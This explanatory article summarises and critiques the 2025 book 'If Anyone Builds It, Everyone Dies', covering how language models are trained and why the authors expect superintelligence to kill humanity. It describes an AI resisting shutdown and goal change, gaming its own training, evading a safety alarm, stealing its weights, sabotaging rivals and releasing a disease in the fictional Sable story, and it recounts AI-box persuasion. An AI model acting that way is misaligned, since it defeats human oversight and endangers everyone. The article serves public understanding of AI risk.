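# If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the 2025 MIRI book's argument that superintelligence means human extinction

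## The book, its authors and how modern AI is made

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It is about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at every kind of mental work. No such system exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds one with today's methods, it will kill every human, and that governments should therefore stop the work leading to it.

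### The thesis and its qualifiers

The book's central claim is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and an understanding of AI even "remotely like" today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". By this claim, a careful laboratory is no safer than a careless one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they are not exaggerating for effect. They call the claim the most direct extrapolation from today's "knowledge, evidence, and institutional conduct", so it rests partly on how companies and governments behave.

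The qualifiers about technique and understanding exclude from the claim a superintelligence built by a quite different method, or by people who understood minds far better than anyone does now. The exemption is narrow, though, because of the word "remotely". The claim would still cover a somewhat improved version of present training, with somewhat more insight into the result. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares answered with the same conditions and spoke of building it "anytime soon".

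The claim is also conditional, and the authors give no date for it. MIRI's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that it can be easy to predict that a technology will arrive but hard to predict when. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government in 1939 that nuclear weapons were coming, but he could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. Forecasts of AI have a poor record. In 2021, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Forecasters with excellent track records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. MIRI concludes that nobody knows when this kind of AI will be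 developed, and that this uncertainty is no reason to think it is far off.

Besides the conditional claim in the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares make a looser prediction that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Jakub Kraus (2025) quotes it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Their reasons are that companies openly plan to build superintelligence and expect to profit, that AI could take over AI research and speed it up, and that no law of physics limits high intelligence to brains. A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone could think superintelligence is fifty years away and still agree that it would be fatal, or expect it in two years and think it would be fine. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in the libertarian magazine Reason, conflates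 the two claims when it says the authors believe research will "inevitably" produce such machines. The book's title begins with "if", and Yudkowsky and Soares write of superintelligence that "its creation can yet be prevented".

The authors describe superintelligence in slightly different ways. Kraus quotes one passage in which it exceeds "every human at almost every mental task" and another in which it is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second is a much higher bar, since eight billion people working together can do a great deal that none of them could do alone.

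### The authors and the publication

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has written about smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years. Soares worked at Microsoft and Google, joined MIRI in 2014 and is now its president. For most of its history the institute did technical research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. MIRI's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* sets a stricter standard for very capable systems, requiring that steering them work in practice, without a catastrophe, even when they can find strategies their creators never considered.

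MIRI gradually lost confidence that anyone would solve this problem in time. On April 1, 2022, in a post that was nominally an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". MIRI's actual new strategy was to make public communication and policy its top priority and continue technical research at a lower priority. In the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff explained that they had become more pessimistic about alignment and, relatively speaking, more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day.

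The book came out of that turn. In the announcement *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares explained that many people are alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and that he and Yudkowsky wanted to "break that logjam". So the book is part of a campaign as well as an argument, and they have been open about this.

Little, Brown and Company published the book in the United States on September 16, 2025. The British edition, subtitled *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, followed two days later. The book is short, at about 60,000 words, and is written for readers with no technical background. It was number 8 on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of October 5, 2025, according to the archive in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). The forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* puts it at number 7 for print and e-books combined. By June 2026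 it was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

The book has three parts. The first explains how developers produce modern AI, and argues that the result would have goals nobody intended and that humanity would lose a conflict with it. The second spends three chapters on one possible story of extinction, in which a fictional AI named Sable escapes its makers' control. The third covers what survival would take, mainly an international ban on frontier training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes this part as the hopeful one because it cites dangers that humanity has handled before, such as the Cold War and the thinning of the ozone layer.

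The book has a free online supplement. MIRI's *Resources for Introduction* advises against reading it from end to end and presents the book as complete without it. The supplement answers common questions about each chapter, such as whether AIs are "just math" or whether language models could advance all the way to superintelligence, and adds longer discussions and a draft treaty. Readers who have only the printed book can miss part of its defense. For example, when Kraus discusses the objection that engineers could test safety methods on weaker systems first, the quoted reply comes from the supplement.

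### How developers make a language model

The "current techniques" in the thesis are those used to build language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in effect an enormous formula. The computer takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them using stored numbers called weights, and puts out new numbers. The weights determine what the network does. Engineers choose the shape of the formula but not the weights.

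MIRI's *A Full Description of an LLM* describes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model has 405 billion weights, which all start out random. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. It turns each token into a list of 16,384 numbers and passes the lists through 126 layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a step called attention adjusts each token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, so that "right" can mean a direction in one sentence and correctness in another. At the end, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

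These probabilities are useless while the weights are random. Training improves them by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces a measured error. A network with a single weight can illustrate one step.

Suppose the network multiplies its input by its weight. The weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct output, the target, is 9. The prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. It misses by 3, and the squared error is 9. The gradient is the rate at which this error changes as the weight grows:

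gradient = 2 × (prediction − target) × input = 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The rule for the update, which the online lesson *Fine-tuning math* gives in its simplest form, is to subtract the gradient times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01:

new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18

The prediction is now 6.54 and the squared error about 6.05. A second step takes the weight to about 2.33 and the error to 4.07, and after twenty steps the weight is about 2.98, close to the ideal value of 3. The step has to be small, because at a step size of 0.2 the weight would jump to 5.6, the prediction to 16.8, and the error to almost 61.

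A model with a trillion weights follows the same rule, but its gradient is a list of a trillion numbers, one for each weight, which the computer calculates in a single backward sweep through the layers. The error measure also differs. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69, so training raises the probability that the model gives to what people actually wrote. Meta's engineers did this with 15.6 trillion tokens. The run took about 38 septillion (3.8 × 10²⁵) arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which is roughly six per weight for each token.

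The other change at this scale is that nobody can interpret the trained weights. In the toy network, a weight of 3 simply triples the input. In Llama, almost every weight takes part in almost every prediction, whether the text is a recipe or a proof. Very many settings of Llama's weights also give about the same error, whereas the single weight had one ideal value. Which setting a training run reaches depends on the random start and the order of the data. Soares estimated that reading aloud just the numbers in Llama's vocabulary entry for "right" would take more than seventeen hours and would teach the reader nothing about what the word means in the model.

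This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call modern AI "grown, not crafted". Engineers write ordinary, legible code, but MIRI's *Why does gradient descent matter?* points out that this code adjusts the weights, and the AI itself is the weights. By contrast, the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained every number in it.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent, have had some success. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce investigated why language models kept answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Its researchers looked at which internal numbers became large while a small Llama model handled the question, and found several normally associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When they suppressed those numbers, the model answered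 correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fix would be trivial in a five-line program. MIRI guesses that the field was somewhere between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to what alignment would need.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University also describes the technology this way. He compares the work to gardening, where one can plant, water and weed a tomato without knowing how the plant works. Kraus, who doubts the book's conclusion, also accepts that chatbots remain opaque. The dispute is over what follows from this, especially whether this kind of training produces goals that nobody chose.

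Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but is not yet an assistant. The guide *How LLMs Learn* describes the next stages as instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and training on human feedback. The second is a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that scores well on a task. The model writes a whole answer or works through a task of many steps, and then a person, another model or an automatic check grades the outcome. If two of eight attempts at a math problem reach the right result, training makes the steps in those two more probable and the steps in the other six less so. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, but reinforcement learning supplies only a grade instead of the correct next token at every point, so the model can score well using a method that no person demonstrated or foresaw.

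### Where readers of the book divide

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process, carried far enough, will produce a superintelligence with its own goals. They believe humanity would lose to it and would not get a second try, so they conclude that the only safe course is not to build it.

Other readers take the danger seriously but expect AI to improve in steps small enough that people can find and fix failures in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. They also expect each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Kraus argues along these lines, calling the book's thesis unproven but granting that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes most people who work on AI safety, himself included, as "uncertain and confused". He also reports that when MIRI had to say what it offered that better-connected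 groups did not, the answer was "moral clarity".

A third group rejects the book's argument as speculation. The reviewer for Reason calls it "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and says the book lacks the extraordinary evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. On this view, no one has demonstrated a danger that needs correcting, even gradually, and a ban would give up the benefits of AI for nothing.

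## Why the authors expect trained AI to want things nobody chose

Chapters 2 to 5 of the book argue from the way developers train AI to what a superintelligence would want. The argument has five premises:

1. AI is grown. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the weights that come out of it, so they can neither write a goal into the system nor read one out.
2. Training for success at hard tasks produces wanting, because steering around obstacles is what succeeds.
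3. What the system comes to want is a proxy, something that went along with the training target without being the same thing.
4. The proxies come apart from the target once the system has options that it lacked in training.
5. Almost none of the resulting goals is best served by keeping humans alive and free.

This argument does not assume that the AI is malicious or that its makers ask for something foolish. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could not even make a superintelligence care about paperclips. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk brought up the story in his interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares described an AI that is put in charge of a paperclip factory but starts producing "farms full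 of lobotomized human puppets" instead.

MIRI's staff wrote *The Problem*, a long statement of the institute's position, separately from the book. *The Problem* distinguishes outer alignment, which is picking the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI regards both as unsolved and inner alignment as the more fundamental problem.

### No place to write a goal

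When ordinary software misbehaves, its makers can usually find the cause. Soares gives the example of the Y2K bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits because that was easier, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Other programmers corrected the code before that year arrived. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened a reporter in 2023, its engineers had no such code to correct, because no line instructed it to threaten reporters.

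Companies constantly change how they train their models, but training acts on behavior. Gradient descent reduces the difference between a model's output and a target, whatever the reason for the output. A network that answers kindly because it cares about the user gets the same score as one that gives the same answer because kind answers score well. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns to associate certain behaviors with certain outcomes but does not come to want you to live.

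Reading a goal out of the weights is no easier. The book, as described in AI Frontiers, compares the weights to DNA. Biologists can link some genes to traits but can't predict a person's behavior from their genome, and AI engineers know even less about what the weights do. Most interpretability research studies activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs, and MIRI considers it harder to explain why the weights produce those activations. A dangerous goal might also be hard to spot, because an AI uses the same machinery to plan and gather resources whether it is doing useful work or harm. Even someone who could read an AI's goals would need a way to change them.

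This premise is based on observation, and few specialists dispute it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the Senate, later admitted it was untrue.

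Even if nobody knows how to read an AI's goals, training might still reliably produce decent ones. To rule that out, Yudkowsky and Soares need a claim about which goals training tends to produce.

### Wanting comes with competence

In the book's sense, an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* leaves open whether such an AI would feel anything.

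By this definition, wanting comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another page of the supplement, describes them from the lowest up. A rock rolling downhill wants nothing. An object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would be acting as though it wanted to reach the bottom. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, but it cannot predict or learn, and if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever.

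In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, inspects the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. Whenever Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. She did this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp caught on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The second wasp is better at feeding her young, and she also looks more as though she wants to feed them. Yudkowsky and Soares think these are the same improvement, and that natural selection kept producing it because it kept helping animals reproduce.

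Their other example is a driver who gets around by memorizing turns. In a town with 100 destinations, this driver would have to memorize up to 9,900 routes (100 × 99), and a single closed road could make hundreds of them useless. A driver who learns the street map can plan any trip and replan when a road closes. Someone who rewarded drivers only for arriving, over enough different trips, would end up with drivers who use maps and keep a destination in mind.

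The same should hold for AI, because companies want it to do things that nobody has done before. Soares's example is curing cancer. If there were a million cancer cures, a developer could train a model on them and get the next one by continuing the pattern. There are none, so the model has to learn general skills on other problems, such as checking every option before giving up. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever preceded a success. Persistence helps with nearly every problem, so training strengthens it more often than a trick that works only in geometry.

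Soares calls an AI's drives and its ability to carry out long tasks "basically one variable". Today's chatbots seem to have no drives of their own, and they also do badly on long tasks. Many people hope for an AI that could run a company for a year and still be a passive tool. Soares compares this to seeing an early chess program lose most of its games and often throw away its queen, then asking for a version that wins but still throws away its queen.

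A system that steers this well would also acquire instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any other goal. These include staying switched on, since it can rarely finish its work otherwise; keeping its present goal, since it is unlikely to achieve that goal if given a new one; and gaining resources, which nearly always help. In MIRI's example, an AI trying to move a ball up a hill has the same reason to get around a person in its way as to get around a wall. Soares grants that an AI could in principle learn to overcome every kind of interference except from its own operators, but thinks this would be unnatural to train.

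This premise rests mainly on theory, though the observations behind it include a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model started a server that the programmers had accidentally left off. The book describes tenacity as "a property of moves that win" rather than of minds. A blogger objects, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies review part 2*, that this is backwards, because people read intention into a winning move afterward. That may be a fair complaint about the vocabulary, but it does not affect the prediction much. A chess program that finds an answer to every attack will beat its opponent whether or not "wants to win" is the right description.

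MIRI's favorite example of goal-directed behavior, the chess program Stockfish, also shows a gap in the argument. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, plays relentlessly to win and adapts to anything its opponent does, but it does nothing to stop a person from closing it, because its goal concerns only the board. So a system can be competent and still want things only within its task. Mounk pressed Soares on this, suggesting that o1 had only done its assigned job by an unexpected route. Soares answered that the incident was evidence of initiative, and that a separate argument is needed to show what the initiative is directed at.

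### Why training produces proxies

Yudkowsky and Soares begin that argument with squirrels, in the supplement's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to. It does not know that hoarding spreads its genes, and it may not even know that hoarding provides food for the winter. Its ancestors with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived more winters, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion.

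Natural selection could in principle have produced a squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan. It would probably have done better, since the few existing studies suggest that real squirrels leave more than 70% of the nuts they hide unrecovered. But a planning squirrel needs a brain that can represent winter, hunger and mating and the links between them, and squirrels had to survive the winter long before any such brain existed. An instinct to store nuts evolved first because small random changes could produce it much more easily.

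The authors make the same argument about human taste. An ideal eater would judge food by its nutritional value. The genes for that would have had to encode a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a link from both to appetite. It was far simpler to make sugar taste good, since sugar usually meant useful calories in the ancestral environment. Taste was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for reproduction, so the authors call human desires "proxies of proxies". They count love and friendship among these desires, and add that knowing where they came from does not make them less precious.

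In their view, gradient descent also strengthens whatever inner mechanism most easily improves the score now, whether or not it is the one the programmers had in mind. They guess that today's models are full of shallow drives like the squirrel's, and that a superintelligence grown this way would pass through such a stage and keep some of those drives.

Their second reason is that the training data do not single out the intended goal. This would apply even if training produced only clever planners with no instincts. Suppose raters judge 1,000 exchanges, and in 990 of them the most helpful answer is also the one the rater likes best. In the other 10, the rater prefers flattery. A model that aims to help will earn the top rating 990 times, and a model that aims at the rater's approval will earn it 1,000 times. Training would therefore slightly favor the model that seeks approval. Even with perfect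 raters, the two models would earn the same ratings, so the ratings would not show which goal a model had learned.

The squirrel and the taste bud are analogies from evolution, but the argument about ambiguous ratings is theoretical and doesn't depend on evolution. Current chatbots also provide some observational evidence. They flatter people, sometimes harmfully, and the supplement attributes this to training on users' approval.

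The authors do not expect an AI's proxies to resemble human ones. According to the supplement's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, natural selection had to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA, and making people honest and friendly was a simple way to make them seem so. Gradient descent can fit an enormous number of conversational patterns into a model, so it needs that shortcut less. A model can learn what a loyal friend would say without becoming one, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without being drunk.

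### What each evolution example shows

A proxy does little harm while it tracks the target. A liking for sweet, salty and fatty food led prehistoric people to food that kept them alive, but it now leads their descendants to Oreos and Doritos. On Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one after "a technological upgrade". Yudkowsky and Soares use junk food to argue that an AI's good behavior in training is weak evidence of how it will behave after it gains new powers.

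Sucralose is their purest example. It satisfies the taste for sweetness without providing the calories that led natural selection to favor that taste. They conclude that a capable mind looks for whatever best satisfies its drives, which may leave out the very part its trainers cared about. An AI that acts subservient while it is weak could later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". The economist Robin Hanson quotes this line in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his critical review of the book.

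The ice cream example is about how hard it is to predict the details of a preference. Someone who had correctly worked out that humans would like sugar and fat would still not have predicted ice cream. It is not the sweetest, saltiest or fattiest thing a person can eat, and people prefer it frozen, although melted ice cream contains the same sugar and fat.

People can know what evolution selected them for and still be content to want other things. Many people who use birth control know why sex evolved. Soares adds that hardly any men spend all their spare time donating to sperm banks, though doing so would spread their genes much further than seeing friends. By analogy, a superintelligence might understand exactly what its makers intended and have no reason to care.

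The peacock's tail illustrates that a simple rule of selection can, on its own, produce something nobody would have guessed from the rule. The tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape, but it helps males reproduce because peahens prefer it. Since it does help reproduction, and no new technology was involved, it is not an example of a proxy that fails when new options appear.

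The authors claim that an AI's wants will drift from the target and that nobody can say beforehand where they will end up. In a passage Hanson quotes, they call the link between training and wants "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle". They do think it is easy to predict that the result will not be what the engineers intended. A reply to Hanson's review disputes that the sweets and the contraception were unpredictable, arguing that a crude detector for something useful will predictably respond to imitations of it.

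Chapter 4 applies the examples to an invented chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to keep users engaged. Astral Codex Ten describes the four versions of its future:

- With no complications at all, a superintelligent Mink keeps humans in cages and makes them chat with it and express delight. The authors say that reality would never be this simple.
- With one minor complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the humans and builds better ones.
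- With a modest complication, certain nonsense inputs set off its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation, as opioids do to the human sense of reward, and it arranges to receive those forever.
- With one big complication, it turns out to prefer angry partners to happy ones, for no reason that anyone could have foreseen.

Mink's nonsense inputs are analogous to sucralose, and its angry partners to the peacock's tail. During training, Mink would say it wants good conversations with people, because that pleases the company. It might not even be lying. A person who has never heard of opioids wouldn't list them among their wishes either.

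Mounk objected to Soares that humans have drifted from what evolution selected for only to a limited extent. People eat too much ice cream and have fewer children, but the species is thriving. Soares replied that junk food is a misleading example because people regret eating it, while most of the divergence consists of things they endorse, such as art, company and meals that cost far more than survival requires. He was also unsure that human genes will last, since many people might give up their biology for a body that did not age.

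Mounk's objection also misplaces humanity in the analogy. Humans correspond to the AI, so human thriving suggests only that the AI might thrive. People today would correspond to evolution's target, the spreading of genes, which matters to humans only as far as it happens to coincide with what they enjoy.

The claim that proxies stop tracking their original targets as options multiply therefore rests mostly on analogy with a single history, that of life on Earth. Whether that history is a good guide to gradient descent is among the most disputed questions about the book. The authors themselves recommend using biological analogies with care.

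### Why humans would not be worth keeping

MIRI gives three reasons to expect that if an AI ends up with strange wants, those wants will leave no room for people. Humans need air, water, sunlight and food, and an AI could use that matter and energy for something else. Humans could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a serious rival. And an AI that expanded its industry exponentially could make the Earth too hot for life within months, even without intending to harm anyone. The authors compare humans to orangutans. Hardly anyone wishes orangutans ill, but people clear their forests because they want the land.

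MIRI claims both that nobody can predict what an AI will want and that nearly everything it might want is fatal. These claims seem to conflict, but MIRI compares the situation to a lottery. A person who buys a ticket doesn't know which number will win, but would be wrong to put the chance of winning at 50%, because most tickets lose. The comparison is sound if training picks goals more or less blindly. If training favors goals close to the intended one, counting the possible goals is little help in judging which are likely. So the premise that humans would not be worth keeping depends heavily on the earlier claims about proxies.

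Economists sometimes reply that humans could be trading partners. By David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 circuits or do 100 repairs, and a person can make 1 circuit or do 10 repairs. In the time each takes to do a repair, the AI could make one circuit and the person only a tenth of one. Both therefore gain if the person does 10 repairs in exchange for 5 circuits. The AI saves enough time to make 10 circuits and gives up 5, and the person gets 5 circuits instead of 1.

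But the law shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking what the other side has. If the land and energy that support the person could run another copy of the AI, that copy would make 100 circuits an hour, while the trade gains the AI only 5. MIRI says the law breaks down when one partner has more to gain from overpowering the other than from trading. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but people turned the surplus horses into glue, and whether the rest survived depended on how fond people were of horses.

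The book gives a similar answer to the idea that an AI would need human workers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary for a Bucknell University course (Dineen, 2026), reports that the book grants that an AI would at first depend on people to run its power supply. The AI would want to automate that supply as soon as it could, because people could turn it off. It wouldn't need to fear death to want this, since most goals are hard to pursue without electricity. The book also points out that humans still breed chickens because no technology makes a better chicken. Being useful has kept chickens in existence, but not in conditions anyone would choose, which is why the premise is about humans being both alive and free.

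According to Dineen, the book argues that an AI would not keep humans as pets because they are too flawed to be worth keeping. Soares's remark about puppets suggests a fuller reason. An AI that liked something about people would probably prefer an engineered substitute, just as people who liked sweetness invented sweeteners.

The authors also doubt that an AI would care about humans just enough to spare them. Even slight care could be enough, because an AI that commanded the resources of many stars would give up very little by letting people keep one planet. People care slightly about all sorts of odd things, and the text on which models train includes the idea of free people getting what they want. But in the supplement's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, the authors guess that AIs will not pick up preferences from whatever concepts that text happens to mention. They also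 argue that caring "in the right way is a narrow target". An AI with a faint liking for something near human happiness could satisfy it with the puppets.

Some people in AI would accept AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans need not be the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they do care about other minds and hope humanity will one day build some that surpass it. But they doubt that a superintelligence built now would necessarily be conscious, or would want a universe with conscious beings in it. Hanson is more hopeful, and thinks joy is probably common among minds of all kinds.

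## Why the authors expect a superintelligence to win

Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that a superintelligence whose goals left no room for people could overcome them, although they don't claim to know how. AI Frontiers reports that they divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls", and that they consider it an easy call that humanity would lose but a hard call how it would happen.

### Predicting an outcome without its path

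The book's plainest example is an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will have melted in ten minutes, even though nobody can predict where a particular water molecule will be by then. The final temperature can also be calculated. If 20 grams of ice at 0°C go into 200 grams of water at 80°C, melting the ice takes about 6,700 joules from the water. Once the meltwater has warmed up, everything is at about 65°C, ignoring heat lost to the glass and the air. This calculation uses only the total energy. There is no need to track individual molecules because almost every arrangement they could fall into has no ice left.

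In the chess example there is an opponent. Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. The loss is still predictable. In the Elo system, the usual way of rating chess players, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula needs no information about openings or tactics.

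Yudkowsky and Soares also cite peoples who had never heard of gunpowder when invaders arrived with guns. These peoples could have prepared for every weapon they knew and still been unprepared for guns. So if nobody today can think of a way for an AI to defeat humanity, that is weak evidence that no way exists.

The inference from chess to AI is that when two sides want incompatible things and one is far better at bringing about what it wants, that side will get its way by one route or another. This holds only if skill decides the contest. Stockfish would have no edge at roulette, and it can lose to a grandmaster who starts a queen ahead. The advantage also has to be general, because skill at chess doesn't stop a losing opponent from closing the program.

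Predictions about ice and chess rest on long experience. Humanity has never faced something smarter than itself, so people look to history for the nearest case. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, uses Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire. With a few hundred Spaniards, Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa and broke the chain of command that united millions of people. But the essay also mentions that the empire was in a civil war and that disease had already weakened its people. The Spaniards were also no more intelligent than the Incas. They had steel, horses and ships, which other people had taken centuries to develop. The conquest is good evidence that a small force can exploit a large society's weak points, but much poorer evidence that intelligence would be enough to do it.

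### The advantages of a machine

Chapter 1 of the book defines superintelligence as a mind far more capable than any human "at almost every sort of steering and prediction problem" (quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*). By definition, then, a superintelligence has a large and general advantage over humans. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would also have several advantages from being a machine.

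According to the supplement's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than a human on existing hardware. At that rate it would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 53 minutes, and it wouldn't need sleep. It could also copy itself. A human takes about twenty years to raise and then has to study, but a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knows. The copies could share what they learned later without putting it into words.

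An AI could also work on its own design. It could build a smarter AI, which could build a smarter one still, in a process the authors call an intelligence explosion. They expect it to reach physical limits eventually, but perhaps only after the AIs had far surpassed human ability.

Their argument doesn't depend on this last possibility. AI Frontiers notes that in the book's fictional story, even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" outcompetes humanity because of its speed and numbers. The best-supported advantages on the list are that an AI can be copied and can work around the clock, since both are already true of existing systems. The figure of 10,000 is an estimate for a system that no one has built, and it applies to how fast the system would think, not how fast it would get things done.

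### Routes out of the computer

Twenty years ago, people often took comfort in an AI's lack of a body and assumed that no developer would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares still answer that assumption at some length, with examples of ingenious hacking. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, considers those pages obsolete, because developers now routinely connect their models to the internet and investors would compete to build automated factories for a superintelligence.

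The simplest route is money, and the book's example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked its audience for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that people will give money to an AI that asks, but spending it on something large without drawing scrutiny would be much harder.

An AI with money could hire people, and it could persuade or blackmail others. The Spectator recounts that in 2002 Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which a person playing an AI locked in a box had two hours of online chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers knew the supposed AI was dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two let it out. The participants kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers.

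The authors also expect that an AI could break into the computers that run power grids and other infrastructure, which would give it leverage over people, and that it would eventually control its own robots.

The most ambitious route Yudkowsky and Soares describe is biological. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimeter across that can double their numbers in less than a day. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which build whatever protein their instructions specify. So self-copying machines at this scale are possible, and they think a good engineer could improve on them, because natural selection can only spread changes that each help on their own. Suppose five genes are very useful together but useless separately, and a tenth of a population carries each. Only one organism in 100,000 (0.1⁵) will have all five, which is too few for selection to spread the combination,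 but an engineer could make all five changes at once.

This shows that such machines can exist, but not how long it would take to design new ones. The supplement's own example of a successful prediction from physics shows how far engineering can lag behind what is physically possible. In 1959 Richard Feynman calculated, based partly on how compactly DNA stores information, that all the books ever written, about a million billion bits, would fit into a speck an eighth of a millimeter wide. The storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is about five times as wide and holds a fifty-seventh as much. Feynman was right about the direction and roughly right about the limit, but engineers still haven't reached it more than sixty years later.

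### The story of Sable

In the story that fills Part II of the book, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. Unlike today's models, Sable has long-term memory, reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words, and gets smarter the more computer chips it runs on at once. AI in Context, a video project of the organization 80,000 Hours, quotes the relevant passages while comparing the book's story with its own version.

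1. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and sets it a large suite of mathematics problems. Sable has more than a trillion thoughts in that time. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them. Along the way its thinking drifts into a new idiom, and a safety alarm that worked on earlier models fails to go off.
2. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers. It arranges its thoughts so that this training will strengthen the aims it wants its later versions to have.
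3. Galvanic releases a weaker version to the public. Copies of it find each other, steal Sable's weights and run them on rented computers. They gather money, human helpers and laboratories, and they quietly sabotage rival AI projects.
4. Sable releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but later gives people cancer. Only AI can find treatments fast enough, so governments and companies hand over more and more computing power and let AI do the work of the sick and the dead.
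5. Once it has enough computing power to be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals, Sable makes itself superintelligent. It no longer needs people. It kills them directly, or they die as its industry heats the planet.

Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an illustration, not a forecast. At several points Sable tries a number of tactics at once, and the narrators remark that it doesn't matter which one works. In the supplement's *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that each of the technologies in the final chapter is speculative. They consider it an "easier call" that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of what physics allows.

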